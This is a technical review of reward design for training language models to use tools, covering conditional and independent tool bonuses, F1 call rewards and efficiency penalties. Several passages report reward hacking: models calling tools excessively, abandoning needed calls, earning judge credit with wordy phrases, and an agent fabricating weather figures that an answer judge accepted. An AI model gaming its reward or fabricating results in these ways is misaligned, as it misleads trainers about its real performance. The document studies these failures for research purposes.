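The ToolsRL study reports that *Pixel Reasoner* averaged 0.8 tool calls per question during training, compared with 3.4 for ToolsRL. Both systems started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. On V-Star, a test of finding small details in large images, the starting model scored 75.9%, *Pixel Reasoner* 86.3% and ToolsRL 92.5%. *Pixel Reasoner* also learned from worked examples, so these scores don't isolate the effect of its bonus.

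### Asking whether the model made enough calls

Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, replaced the answer check. Their method, RLTR, trains a planner that can search the web and run code. A separate language model then writes the answer from what the planner found. To set the planner's reward, a judge model checks whether any necessary call is missing. The reward also includes penalties for repeated calls and errors, and a rollout with an invalid format scores −1.

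The method suits questions without a reference answer, which made up most of the company data that Li and colleagues used. In one example, a user asks for the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. The agent looks up Beijing but makes up the figures for Shanghai. A judge of the final answer accepts it, while the completeness judge detects that the agent never looked up Shanghai.

To compare the two kinds of judgement, Li and colleagues had people label 925 rollouts and answers as right or wrong. The labels matched 74.59% of the completeness verdicts and 65.30% of the answer verdicts. The judge in this test was a much larger model than the one used for rewards in training, so the training rewards may have been less accurate.

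The difference is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 84.64 for completeness and 76.17 for answers. If these are standard F1 scores for detecting right answers, the completeness judge approved about 647 right answers and rejected about 43 wrong ones, while the answer judge approved about 513 and rejected about 91. At least 70% of the answers were therefore right, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with the labels at least that often. The completeness judge did better mainly because it rejected fewer right answers, but it also caught fewer wrong ones, despite its success in the weather example.

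The trained 8-billion-parameter agents nevertheless showed clear differences. The last column gives accuracy on 855 public questions that two much larger models couldn't answer without tools:

| Training | Complete calls, normal questions | Complete calls, hard questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agent, worked examples | 66.0% | 40.4% | 41.4% |
| Whole agent, then answer reward | 69.6% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
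| Planner, worked examples | 67.2% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| Planner, then completeness reward | 82.7% | 54.5% | 51.6% |

The gains in completeness are partly circular, because the planner was trained on a judgement very similar to the one that measures completeness. Final-answer correctness is a better test, and RLTR led by 6.4 points on it. But the planner was already 3.0 points ahead before reinforcement learning, so the remaining 3.4 points reflect the change of reward and everything else that differed between the two runs. The same subtraction gives 3.3 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

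RLTR also increased the number of turns during training, while the answer reward did not. The increase was clear when training with PPO, but calls barely grew with GRPO. The GRPO planner still answered 47.4% of the public questions correctly, 3.0 points more than before reinforcement learning, so a completeness reward can evidently improve the choice of calls without adding many. Li and colleagues kept the reward in place for the whole run, so they didn't test whether the calls would last without it.

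### When tool rewards and answer rewards share one score

In *SLCA-GRPO*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results from an adapted version of RLTR. They trained models on simulated tools and counted a rollout as a success if its calls closely matched a reference. With a 7-billion-parameter model, RLTR succeeded on 65.5% of test questions, compared with 72.1% for training on worked examples alone and 76.6% for ordinary GRPO, whose reward combined the quality of the calls with the quality of the final reply.

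Both RLTR and the GRPO baseline scored the calls, so this isn't a fair comparison of a log-based reward with an answer reward. Only the baseline's reward compared the calls closely with reference calls, which is also how the test defined success. RLTR's reward was coarser, judging whether the calls were complete, and RLTR also used a separate planner with its own worked examples. The result does suggest that a completeness check is a poor substitute for detailed feedback when reference calls are available.

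Zhan and colleagues mainly worry that a single advantage for the whole rollout mixes up mistakes in calling tools with mistakes in using the results. In one of their examples, a user asks where an order is. The model retrieves the order's history instead of its status, but the history happens to contain the answer, so the reply is right. A good score for the reply can then reinforce the wrong call. When a model retrieves the right refund policy but misreads it, a bad score for the reply can penalize the correct call.

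Their method, SLCA-GRPO, calculates separate advantages for tool use and the final reply within each group. The first applies only to the text before the reply, including the tool calls, and the second applies only to the reply. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they compared SLCA-GRPO with a single combined advantage and with a reward for the reply alone. The second column below comes from τ²-Bench, in which agents help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

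| Reward | Calls match the reference | Customer tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply only | 73.4% | 34.5% |
| Calls and reply, one combined advantage | 76.6% | 31.9% |
| Calls and reply, separate advantages | 79.1% | 41.0% |

Each figure is an average of three runs. Adding the tool reward in the ordinary way improved the calls on questions like those in training, but it didn't help agents complete customer tasks, where the 2.6-point drop is within the variation between runs. Keeping the tool reward's advantage separate, as Zhan and colleagues did, raised task completion by 9.1 points over the combined version.

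In the training runs that Zhan and colleagues plot, models trained with separate advantages ended with slightly fewer tool turns and higher success rates than those trained with a combined advantage. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the combined reward encouraged models to make unnecessary calls. The tool reward continued throughout training here too, so the experiment doesn't test whether tool use would persist without it.

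### Step rewards can help without restoring calls

A log-based reward can also improve an agent that never stopped using its tools. *MLToolBench* (2026) trains agents to develop machine-learning models and compares a reward for the outcome alone with one that adds a score for each action. Both setups used the same training data, tools, starting model and number of rollouts. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the action scores raised success from 39.2% to 52.4% on tasks like those in training, and from 33% to 36% on less familiar ones. With a 35-billion-parameter model, success rose from 48.0% to 69.2% on tasks like those in training, and from 44% to 48% on less familiar ones.

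The researchers then shuffled the scores among actions of the same broad type within a task, so a good diagnostic step might receive the score of a poor one. The larger model still gained 11.2 points on familiar tasks, about half of the 21.2 it gained with the correct scores. Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on giving each action its own score. On less familiar tasks, the gain was one point with shuffled scores and four with correct ones, though each point is only one success in 100 attempts.

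In some settings, a log-based reward lowers the number of calls. An agent in *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) made 3.11 calls per question after training on final answers alone. A reward for gathering necessary evidence without repetition reduced this to 1.55, with similar overall accuracy. The answer-only run used a smaller set of training questions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Since final-answer training doesn't always make calls rare, it helps to check the tool log before adding a reward to bring them back.

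Combining a log-based reward with an answer check isn't always an improvement either. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trains a model to use chemistry tools and rewards it for making the same calls as a reference solution. Adding a reward for the answer didn't help, and it produced the least stable training run. The answer check required numbers to match the reference exactly, and only 57% did, although 92% were within 1% of the right value. The check therefore marked many good answers as wrong, including answers the model had reached with the right calls.

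## Should tool calls earn reward when the final answer is wrong?

A model can search well and still answer wrongly. A conditional tool bonus gives it nothing for that search, while an independent bonus rewards the search anyway. Published experiments give conflicting evidence about which is better. In one, tool calls disappeared under a conditional bonus, and in another, an independent bonus led to too many tool calls.

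### Four experiments that disagree

*FaithEyes* trains a model to answer questions about images by writing Python that crops, rotates or enhances them. The same model, in a separate role, judges whether each new image shows what the question asks about. The tool reward is the share of calls that ran and produced a helpful image:

$$r_{\text{tool}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{tool}}}$$

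The total reward includes 0.2 times this share, whether or not the answer is right. When the researchers added it only for right answers, the proportion of calls that failed to run spiked twice, reaching about 18%, and the number of calls fell to nearly zero and never recovered. When they added it regardless of the answer, failures stayed low and the model settled at about one call per question. The comparison doesn't include accuracy.

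In *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a model judges which of two long answers to a question is better, and it can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical papers first. Choosing a suitable search tool earns a bonus with a weight of 0.5. Without the bonus, the model avoided searching and judged less accurately. When it got the bonus only if its judgment was correct, it searched and judged well. When it got the bonus even if its judgment was wrong, it searched too much, which Hu and colleagues class as reward hacking. Doubling the weight of the bonus for correct judgments made no significant difference.

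Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, compared the same three options on competition mathematics. Their bonus is 0.1 for running any code plus 0.01 per call, up to a maximum of 1. They first fine-tuned a model on 20,000 worked examples, then trained each version for 100 steps. These are averages over the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems:

| Reward | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
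| Before reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 5.4 |
| No tool reward | 60.2% | 5.7 |
| Tool reward on all answers | 61.4% | 6.2 |
| Tool reward on right answers only | 62.6% | 6.3 |

The conditional bonus beat the independent bonus by only 1.2 points, which is less than one problem out of the 60 in the two tests. Raising the conditional bonus to 0.2 for running code lowered the score by 0.9 points, and raising it to 0.02 per call lowered it by 0.8. Making the bonus conditional therefore mattered about as much as modest changes in its size.

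*DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found clearer evidence for the conditional bonus. This is hard to reconcile with *FaithEyes*, because both studies trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to inspect images, and *FaithEyes* took some of its questions from *DeepEyes*. Without a bonus, the *DeepEyes* model soon stopped zooming. With an independent bonus, it kept zooming a little but didn't zoom more as training went on. With a conditional bonus, it gradually zoomed more, and it scored 0.8 to 3.0 points higher than with the independent bonus on three tests of fine detail.

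The run without a bonus is harder to interpret because something besides the missing zooms probably went wrong. It scored 53.4% on one of those tests, where the model had scored 68.8% before training and 75.4% after training to reason in text alone.

### What a bonus is worth on a hard question

In *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026), the agent earns a bonus of 0.1 only when it solves a mathematics problem after using at least one tool. On a problem that it solves in one rollout out of fifty, the bonus adds an average of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the reward for calling a tool. A bonus of the same size given whether or not the answer is correct would add 0.1. This weak incentive is central to *FaithEyes*, which argues that a model earns nothing for using the tool properly on a question it can't answer, so nothing discourages it from writing broken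 code.

GRPO makes the conditional bonus even weaker on such a problem. In a group of eight rollouts, all the answers are wrong 85% of the time, and no rollout earns the bonus. Exactly one answer is right 14% of the time. The bonus then raises the only non-zero reward from 1 to 1.1, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase. The conditional bonus can therefore change the advantages in only about 1% of groups.

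*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) links this loss of information to less accurate updates and, in some cases, early training failure. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (2026) cites a similar result for penalties, whose size can vanish when right answers are rare.

The same cancellation makes an independent bonus surprisingly strong. Suppose that three rollouts in a group of eight call a tool. Their average advantage depends on the bonus as follows:

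| Right answers in the group | No bonus | Conditional bonus of 0.1 | Independent bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +1.29 |
| One, from a tool rollout | +0.63 | +0.63 | +0.76 |
| All eight | 0 | +1.29 | +1.29 |

When every rollout for a question gets the answer wrong, their rewards differ only by the tool-call bonus. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so a bonus of 0.001 would have practically the same effect as a much larger one. A bonus that doesn't depend on correctness therefore trains the model hardest to call tools on questions where every rollout failed and we can't tell whether the calls helped. If the bonus rewards any call, the model learns to make calls that don't help answer the question.

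In the last row, where all eight answers are right, the conditional bonus pushes the model just as strongly towards calling the tool, even though direct answers were right too. A conditional bonus can therefore have almost no effect on questions that need a tool and a large effect on questions that don't.

Not dividing by the standard deviation preserves the size of the bonus, so the tool rollouts in the all-wrong group would have an advantage of only +0.0625. But when Liu and colleagues removed the division while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool calls, the model never learned the required output format. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) instead sets a minimum for the denominator in groups where most rollouts succeed, so that small differences in efficiency don't dominate the update. Applying a minimum of 0.3 to the all-wrong group would reduce the advantage from +1.29 to +0.21.

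A more general argument for the conditional form comes from Liu and colleagues, who observe that a model tends to maximise an easy reward first, even if the harder one has the larger weight. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often the model went over the limit. Giving the length reward only for right answers raised accuracy on AIME problems from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO, though the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Making a tool call is likewise much easier than solving a hard problem, but the comparison is imperfect because a length limit competes with accuracy, while a good tool call helps it.

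### How much good work ends in a wrong answer?

The case for rewarding calls in failed rollouts depends on how many of those calls were good. *EviBack* (2026) measured this in the first eight steps of training a small search agent. Of 512 groups of eight rollouts, 353 contained no right answer at all. The researchers labelled 240 of the zero-reward rollouts by hand and used them to estimate what had happened in the rest:

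| What happened in zero-reward rollouts | Share |
|---|---|
| The model hadn't found enough clear evidence | 64.5% |
| It had the evidence, but its answer was wrong, partial or unfinished | 18.9% |
| Its answer was right, but the wording didn't match the reference exactly | 16.7% |

A conditional bonus would not have rewarded good searches in nearly a fifth of these rollouts. An independent bonus for any search would have rewarded those rollouts, but also more than three times as many that hadn't found the evidence. A better answer check would help the last group more than a tool bonus would.

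Several designs are meant to reward only the useful part of a failed rollout. *SIGHT* (2026) scores an answer by how many words it shares with the reference. If there is no overlap, the model still gets 0.2 when the evidence it extracted contains the right answer. Oddly, this means an answer with an overlap score of 0.1 earns less than one with no overlap whose evidence contains the right answer. The model also writes the extracted evidence, so it could try to collect the 0.2 by listing many candidate answers there.

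*OASES* (2026) scores each search separately. After every search, an evaluator tries to answer the question from what the agent has found so far, and the search's reward is the change in the evaluator's score. In one example, a search that identified a film's director raised the score from 0.333 to 0.667. A misleading search lowers the score, so its reward is negative. This addresses the worry about rewarding calls that don't help, but the developer has to run an evaluator throughout training.

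*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) gives wrong rollouts partial credit for naming key people, places or other entities in the model's written reasoning. It doesn't look for these names in the search results, because the model can overlook a decisive name that appears there. In early experiments, a language model judged the matches, and the agent learned to earn credit with wordy phrases that didn't contain the right names, so the researchers switched to exact text matching.

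A developer can also use different reward rules for different tools. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) rewards correct use of the tools a task is known to require, such as rotation for an upside-down image, even when the final answer is wrong. It rewards optional tools only when the answer is right. The reward is therefore independent of the answer where the developer knows what a good call looks like, and conditional on it elsewhere.

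### Which differences could explain the conflict?

The four experiments differ in almost everything that affects a tool bonus:

| | *FaithEyes* | Hu and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions about images | Picking the better of two answers | Competition mathematics | Questions about images |
| Questions the model never gets right | Kept | Rare, since a guess is right half the time | Dropped during training | Removed beforehand |
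| What earns the bonus | Share of calls that run and help | A suitable choice of search tool | Running code, with more for each call | Any zoom |
| Weight or size | 0.2 | 0.5 or 1 | 0.11 for one call | 1, as *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* reproduces it |
| Worked examples beforehand | 457,000 | None | 20,000 | None |

Prior training is the least convincing explanation. The *FaithEyes* model stopped calling its tool under the conditional bonus despite prior training on 457,000 worked examples, while the same kind of bonus succeeded in the two studies that used no such examples. The difficulty of the tool may matter more. The *DeepEyes* model only has to give the corners of a box to zoom, and Hu and colleagues' model only has to write a query. The *FaithEyes* model must write working Python, so its calls can fail in more ways.

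The size of the bonus probably matters too. A conditional bonus can't lower the average reward for calling. If calls vanish anyway, they were probably hurting accuracy and the bonus was too small to compensate. Suppose direct answers are right 60% of the time and every call qualifies for the full bonus. By the break-even formulas given earlier, with a weight of 0.2, calling earns more reward on average than answering directly if tool rollouts are right more than 50% of the time for a conditional bonus, or 40% for an independent one. With a weight of 0.5, the thresholds fall to 40% and 10%.

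The conditional bonus is especially easy to earn on the task in *OPENREWARD*. A model that picks a suitable tool, ignores the results and answers by coin toss earns an average of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. A separate model that Hu and colleagues trained on the same data without tools was right 68% of the time, so answering directly at that level would earn less than the useless search. The bonus was therefore easily large enough to sustain searching, but requiring a correct answer did little to discourage pointless searches.

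An independent bonus would give the coin-tosser 1.0 on average, which is consistent with the excessive searching. However, the two versions may differ in more than the condition. Hu and colleagues describe the conditional bonus as 1 for a correct tool choice and 0 otherwise, before weighting, but give the independent version a total range of −0.5 to 1.5, which implies a penalty for bad choices.

The definition of a good call could explain why rewarding calls independently of the final answer led to excessive calling in *OPENREWARD* but not in *FaithEyes*. In *FaithEyes*, an extra useless call lowers the share of helpful calls, so the model can't earn more by calling repeatedly. Raising the reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.8 left the average at about one call, although accuracy fell at the higher weights. *OPENREWARD* checks which search tool the model chose, not whether the query was sensible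 or the results were relevant.

Unanswerable questions are the likeliest explanation for the conflict between *FaithEyes* and *DeepEyes*. *DeepEyes* removed questions that the starting model always or never answered correctly. For its fine-detail questions, it also kept only those the model could solve when it zoomed in on the right region. The conditional bonus therefore had plenty of successful calls to reward. *FaithEyes* removed only questions that its model always answered correctly, so it kept the hard questions, on which a conditional bonus has almost no effect.

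The same factor may account for the tiny differences in *AgentMath*. Luo and colleagues filter out groups whose answers are all wrong or all right, so their independent bonus never acted on all-wrong groups, where it differs most from a conditional bonus.

### A comparison that would separate them

Researchers could use the model, tool and judge from *FaithEyes* to train one version with no bonus, one with a conditional bonus and one with an independent bonus. They would run each version twice, with and without the questions that the starting model never answers. If those questions cause the collapse, the model trained with the conditional bonus should keep calling the tool when they are removed. If it stops calling the tool either way, broken code or a bonus that is too small is the better explanation.

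The comparison also needs a version in which the conditional and independent bonuses are equal on average. Otherwise, the conditional bonus could fail simply because it is smaller on average. If half of the tool rollouts are right, a conditional weight of 0.4 gives the same average bonus as an independent weight of 0.2.

A second experiment could use the task from *OPENREWARD* to test how the definition of a good call affects searching. One model would earn an independent bonus for choosing a suitable search tool, and another would earn it only if the search returned relevant evidence. If the looser definition caused the excessive searching, the second model should search less without losing accuracy. Both experiments would need several training runs per version, since the accuracy differences in *AgentMath* and *DeepEyes* were only a few points.

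## What goes wrong when the reward counts calls?

Rewards that depend on the number of tool calls have led some models to make too many calls and others to make none. One chemistry model's reward had no penalty for extra calls, and the model made so many that it almost never reached an answer. A larger model, trained to research questions on the web, learned to make no calls at all because its reward was highest for answers that used the fewest.

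### When extra calls cost nothing

The questions in *One Policy Is Enough*, the chemistry study mentioned earlier, need a chain of two to six calls, with an average of 3.15. For example, the model looks up a compound's identification number, then uses it to look up the molecular weight. Each question comes with a list of reference calls. One reward the researchers tried was recall, the share of these reference calls that the model made with the right arguments. Another was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's calls that match the reference.

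They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each reward for 100 steps, without worked examples beforehand. Recall and precision in this table are for the names of the tools:

| Reward | Calls per question | Recall | Precision | Rollouts without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18.33 | 98.3% | 19.7% | 97% |
| F1 | 3.06 | 90.0% | 94.3% | 0% |

An extra call can raise recall, if it happens to match a reference call that the model had missed, but it can never lower it. The model therefore had a reason to keep calling and no reason to stop. About half of its calls went to a tool it had already used. The reward also ignored the final answer, so the model lost nothing by using up its budget before writing one. (The average of 18.33 is higher than the study's stated limit of 16 calls. The precision and recall figures imply about 15.7, so the study may have counted calls in two different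 ways.)

The F1 reward also ignored the final answer, yet every rollout ended with one. Surplus calls lower this reward, so the model scores higher by stopping, and in this system it stops by answering. Two other versions of F1, one based only on tool names and one that also scored the answer, led to almost the same number of calls. The gain in precision came with an eight-point drop in recall. Training the model on worked examples beforehand recovered most of that loss, with recall of 95.2% and precision of 96.3%.

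### Why F1 gives the model a place to stop

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, used the same idea without a list of reference calls. They broke each training question into sub-tasks and built a working tool for each one. If a question needs $n$ sub-tasks, and the agent solves $m$ of them with $c$ calls, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{n} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{m}{c} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2m}{n + c}$$

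Suppose that a question has four sub-tasks:

| What the agent does | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 1 call and solves 1 sub-task | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Makes 4 calls and solves 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Makes 5 calls and solves all 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Makes 16 calls and solves all 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Recall is the same for the last two agents, and precision is highest for the agent that did the least work. F1 is highest for the agent that finished the task with one unnecessary call.

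The formulas also show when one more call is worth making. Let $s$ be the chance that the next call solves another sub-task. The call raises expected recall if $s$ is above zero, but it raises expected precision only if $s$ is above $m/c$, the current precision, and expected F1 only if $s$ is above $m/(n+c)$, half the current F1. After four calls that solved three sub-tasks, these thresholds are 0, 75% and 37.5%. After a single successful call, precision is 1 and no further call can raise it, so a model rewarded for precision does best to stop with three sub-tasks unsolved.

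Tian and colleagues tested all three rewards, recall, precision and F1, with the same starting model, data and training settings. With recall alone, the number of turns rose sharply, and the long rollouts destabilised training until it collapsed. With precision alone, the number of turns fell sharply, and training collapsed later. With F1, both stayed stable. Because only the reward changed, this is much better evidence about the effect of counting calls than a comparison between separate systems.

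The models improved even though their call counts stayed stable. Reinforcement learning with F1 raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on multi-turn Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tasks from 52.1% to 64.3%. The model averaged 3.1 steps per sub-task both before and after.

### A charge for calls can be too strict

F1 treats every call that doesn't solve a sub-task or match the reference as waste. Some of these calls may be useful, such as listing the files in a folder before opening one. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, leave room for them. Their reward includes a recall-like score for completing the reference steps, and they expected that score to encourage surplus calls. They therefore subtract a penalty, but only when the agent exceeds a budget of about one and a half times the number of reference calls:

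$$\text{penalty} = 0.5 \times \frac{\max(0,\ c - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n + \lceil 0.5\,n \rceil$$

Here $n$ is the number of reference calls and $c$ is the number the agent made. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six calls. An agent that makes nine calls gets a penalty of 0.25, which is weighted by 0.15 and so changes the total reward by only 0.0375.

With this budget, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.0% on the Berkeley multi-turn tasks. It scored 25.0% with no penalty and 22.4% with a penalty that began at the first surplus call. This stricter penalty also gave the lowest score of the three on customer-service tasks, but a slightly higher score than the others on a third benchmark.

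A strict penalty isn't always harmful. The penalty of 0.05 per call in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* removed most of a model's calls with little loss of accuracy, probably because so many of those calls were unnecessary.

### Paying more for right answers that use fewer calls

A reference list isn't available for most questions, so Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, estimate the necessary number of calls from the model's own successes. Their method, OTC-PO, multiplies the reward for a right answer by an efficiency score. In the GRPO version, $n$ is the fewest calls in any right rollout for the question so far, $m$ is the number in the current rollout, and $c$ is the maximum number allowed:

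$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m = n = 0 \\ \cos\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{2m + c}\right) & \text{if } n = 0 \text{ and } m > 0 \\ \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{m + n}\right) & \text{if } n > 0 \end{cases}$$

When $n$, the fewest calls in any correct rollout so far for a question, is 2, a correct answer with two calls earns a reward of 1 and one with four calls earns 0.87. If the model then answers the question correctly once without calling a tool, $n$ falls to 0 and stays there. With a limit of four calls, a correct answer with two calls then earns only 0.71.

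Wang and colleagues multiply the score for a correct answer by the score for making few calls, so a wrong answer gets no reward however few calls the model made. They chose multiplication because adding the two scores let the model increase its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

The method made models call tools much less often. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO went from 3.28 searches per question to 1.04, while its accuracy fell only from 44.9% to 44.6%. But the same method lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by nearly five points.

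But even with multiplication, the reward still favours making no calls, and GRPO can make this bias very strong. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are right, seven with one call and one with none. With the same limit of four, each rollout with a call earns 0.87 and the direct answer earns 1. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the direct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38, the same as if only the direct answer had been right. Easy questions can therefore strongly discourage calls, and the effect can spread to questions that need the tool.

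### The model that stopped calling

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, found that OTC-PO could train a model to stop calling tools. They used their own implementation to train models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which could search the web, fetch pages, run Python and read files. After step 300, the largest model's calls fell to 0.01 per rollout, while the two smaller models kept calling tools. In a second run of 1,000 steps, the largest model again stopped calling tools altogether, and its success rate on the training tasks also fell, so it had stopped making calls that it needed.

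Before the collapse, the training had looked successful on GAIA, a benchmark of long research tasks. An earlier checkpoint of the 27-billion-parameter model answered 52.1% of the questions correctly with an average of 5.57 calls per question, compared with 51.3% and 10.66 calls for the untrained model. On 2Wiki, where most questions need two facts, the same checkpoint was already worse than the untrained model, with 66.8% correct compared with about 80%.

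Only the largest model collapsed, but Ye and colleagues also trained it with a higher learning rate, so its size may not be the cause. The learning rate alone can't explain the collapse either, because their own method remained stable at that size and learning rate. A larger model may also answer more questions directly, which would set $n$ to 0 more often.

### Pricing calls against a fixed budget

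CARE-PO, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, sets a budget for each task before training, so the target doesn't tighten as the model makes fewer calls. A judge model reads a recorded successful solution, reduces it to the essential steps and lists the evidence that they require. The number of essential steps becomes the budget $B$. The reward is then

$$R = V \times \big[1 + 0.5\tanh(\gamma(1 - u))\big], \qquad u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{exact repeats}}{B} + (1 - C)$$

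where $C$ is the share of the listed evidence that appears in the tool results. $V$ is 1 for a right answer. For a wrong one it is a small fraction of $C$, low enough that a wrong answer never earns more than a right one. The cost $u$ charges for missing evidence as well as for calls, and it charges exact repeats twice. The factor $\gamma$ depends on an effort setting in the prompt, which lets a user choose between fewer calls and more thorough work.

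For a task with a budget of four and $\gamma = 1$, right answers earn these rewards:

| Rollout with a right answer | Cost $u$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No calls, no evidence | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 calls, all the evidence | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| 4 calls, all the evidence | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 calls including an exact repeat, all the evidence | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| 8 calls, all the evidence | 2 | 0.62 |

A lucky guess earns no more than a careful answer that used the whole budget, whereas OTC-PO would give the guess the highest possible reward. A wrong guess made with no tool calls earns 0.

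If every rollout in a group failed without calling a tool, all of them would score 0 and GRPO would get no training signal. As another safeguard, Ye and colleagues therefore add the recorded solution to each group of eight as a ninth member. It raises the group's average, so the eight failures get negative advantages.

At all three model sizes, fewer than 3% of rollouts in the last fifth of training made no calls. On GAIA, the 27-billion-parameter model at low effort answered 57.4% of the questions, with an average of 5.20 calls per question. The 9-billion-parameter model, however, lost accuracy on all four sets of shorter questions. On 2Wiki, its score fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort.

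It isn't clear which part of CARE-PO prevented the collapse. Ye and colleagues removed the penalty for missing evidence only from the 9-billion-parameter model, and OTC-PO hadn't collapsed at that size either. Without the penalty, calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00 per question. Ye and colleagues report no run without the recorded solution. The method also needs a successful solution for every training task, which a developer may not have.

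### Full marks for making no call

A mistake in the formula can have the same effect as a moving target. *S1-VL* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model from ScienceOne AI that answers scientific questions about images, can write Python to crop or enhance them. Its first reward was

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

The three terms score the answer's accuracy, its consistency with the reasoning and any cropped image, and the efficiency of tool use. The developers meant the efficiency term to discourage repeated calls, so they gave full marks for zero or one call and fewer marks for more, but the model stopped using the tool entirely.

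Under this formula, a call could at best match the reward for a direct answer. A consistent right answer earned 1.0 without a call. With one call, it earned 1.0 if the crop showed what the question required and 0.85 if it didn't, because a bad crop halved the consistency score.

The corrected reward gives no efficiency marks for avoiding the tool and adds a bonus for using it:

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{tool}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{bonus}}$$

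$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} 0 & n = 0 \\ 1 & n = 1 \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\dfrac{(n-1)\pi}{7}\right) & 1 < n \le 8 \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{bonus}} = \begin{cases} 0 & n = 0 \\ 1 & n \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls. A rollout in the wrong format scores −1. According to *S1-VL*, a wrong answer also reduces the whole reward to 0, although the published formula leaves this out.

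A consistent right answer now earns 0.8 without a call, 1.0 with one good crop and 0.85 with one bad crop. Even with eight calls, it earns 0.9 if the last crop is good. The developers report that the model now kept using its tool. However, the new formula also rewards a pointless crop on a question the model can answer directly. Even if the model is always right without the tool, one call per question earns more as long as the crops pass the check and accuracy stays above 80%.

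### What the number of calls can and can't show

A count of zero shows that no tool contributed to the answer, and a count at the limit strongly suggests that the answer is wrong. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model from Ye and colleagues used all 20 permitted calls in 15.6% of its rollouts on GAIA, and almost all of those rollouts gave a wrong answer.

Counts between the extremes are much harder to interpret. On one GAIA task, three versions of the 27-billion-parameter model all answered correctly, with 3, 7 and 15 calls. Most of the extra calls in the longest rollout repeated a search or probed the same data for a field name, while the seven-call rollout used its extra calls to cross-check the answer. The count also rose with excessive searching in *OPENREWARD* and with the small bonus in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, which increased both helpful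 and harmful crops. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that an agent without efficiency rewards may search more and more without becoming more accurate, and that this can look like diligence on a dashboard.

Dividing by the number of calls doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues measure "tool productivity", the number of right answers per call. Their best score on Natural Questions is 0.448, but a model that has collapsed to 0.01 calls per question would score 30 if it guessed 30% of the answers correctly.

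To find out what the calls contributed, Ye and colleagues had a judge model read 221 rollouts from two untrained models. It found that 68% of the calls could be deleted or merged without breaking the chain of evidence. Of the 221 rollouts, 183 contained at least one such call, and the judge sorted their problems into three kinds, which often occurred together:

| Problem | Share of the 183 rollouts | Wrong answers among them |
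|---|---|---|
| Calls that brought no new information | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeats of an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| A useful clue that the model never followed up | 41.5% | 73.7% |

A penalty per call addresses the most common problem, which was also the one least associated with wrong answers. The penalty is the same for repeated and productive calls, so it may discourage the agent from making a call that would have followed up a missed clue.

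A drop in the number of calls is just as ambiguous. When CARE-PO cut the 9-billion-parameter model's calls on GAIA from 8.26 to 3.42 at low effort, the judge classed 58% of the eliminated calls as repeats and 20% as uninformative, but 21% as necessary. To avoid discouraging necessary calls, a reward has to depend on whether each call was needed. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) does this by penalizing only the calls that a judge labels unnecessary.

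## Do rewarded calls affect the answer, and does the model report them truthfully?

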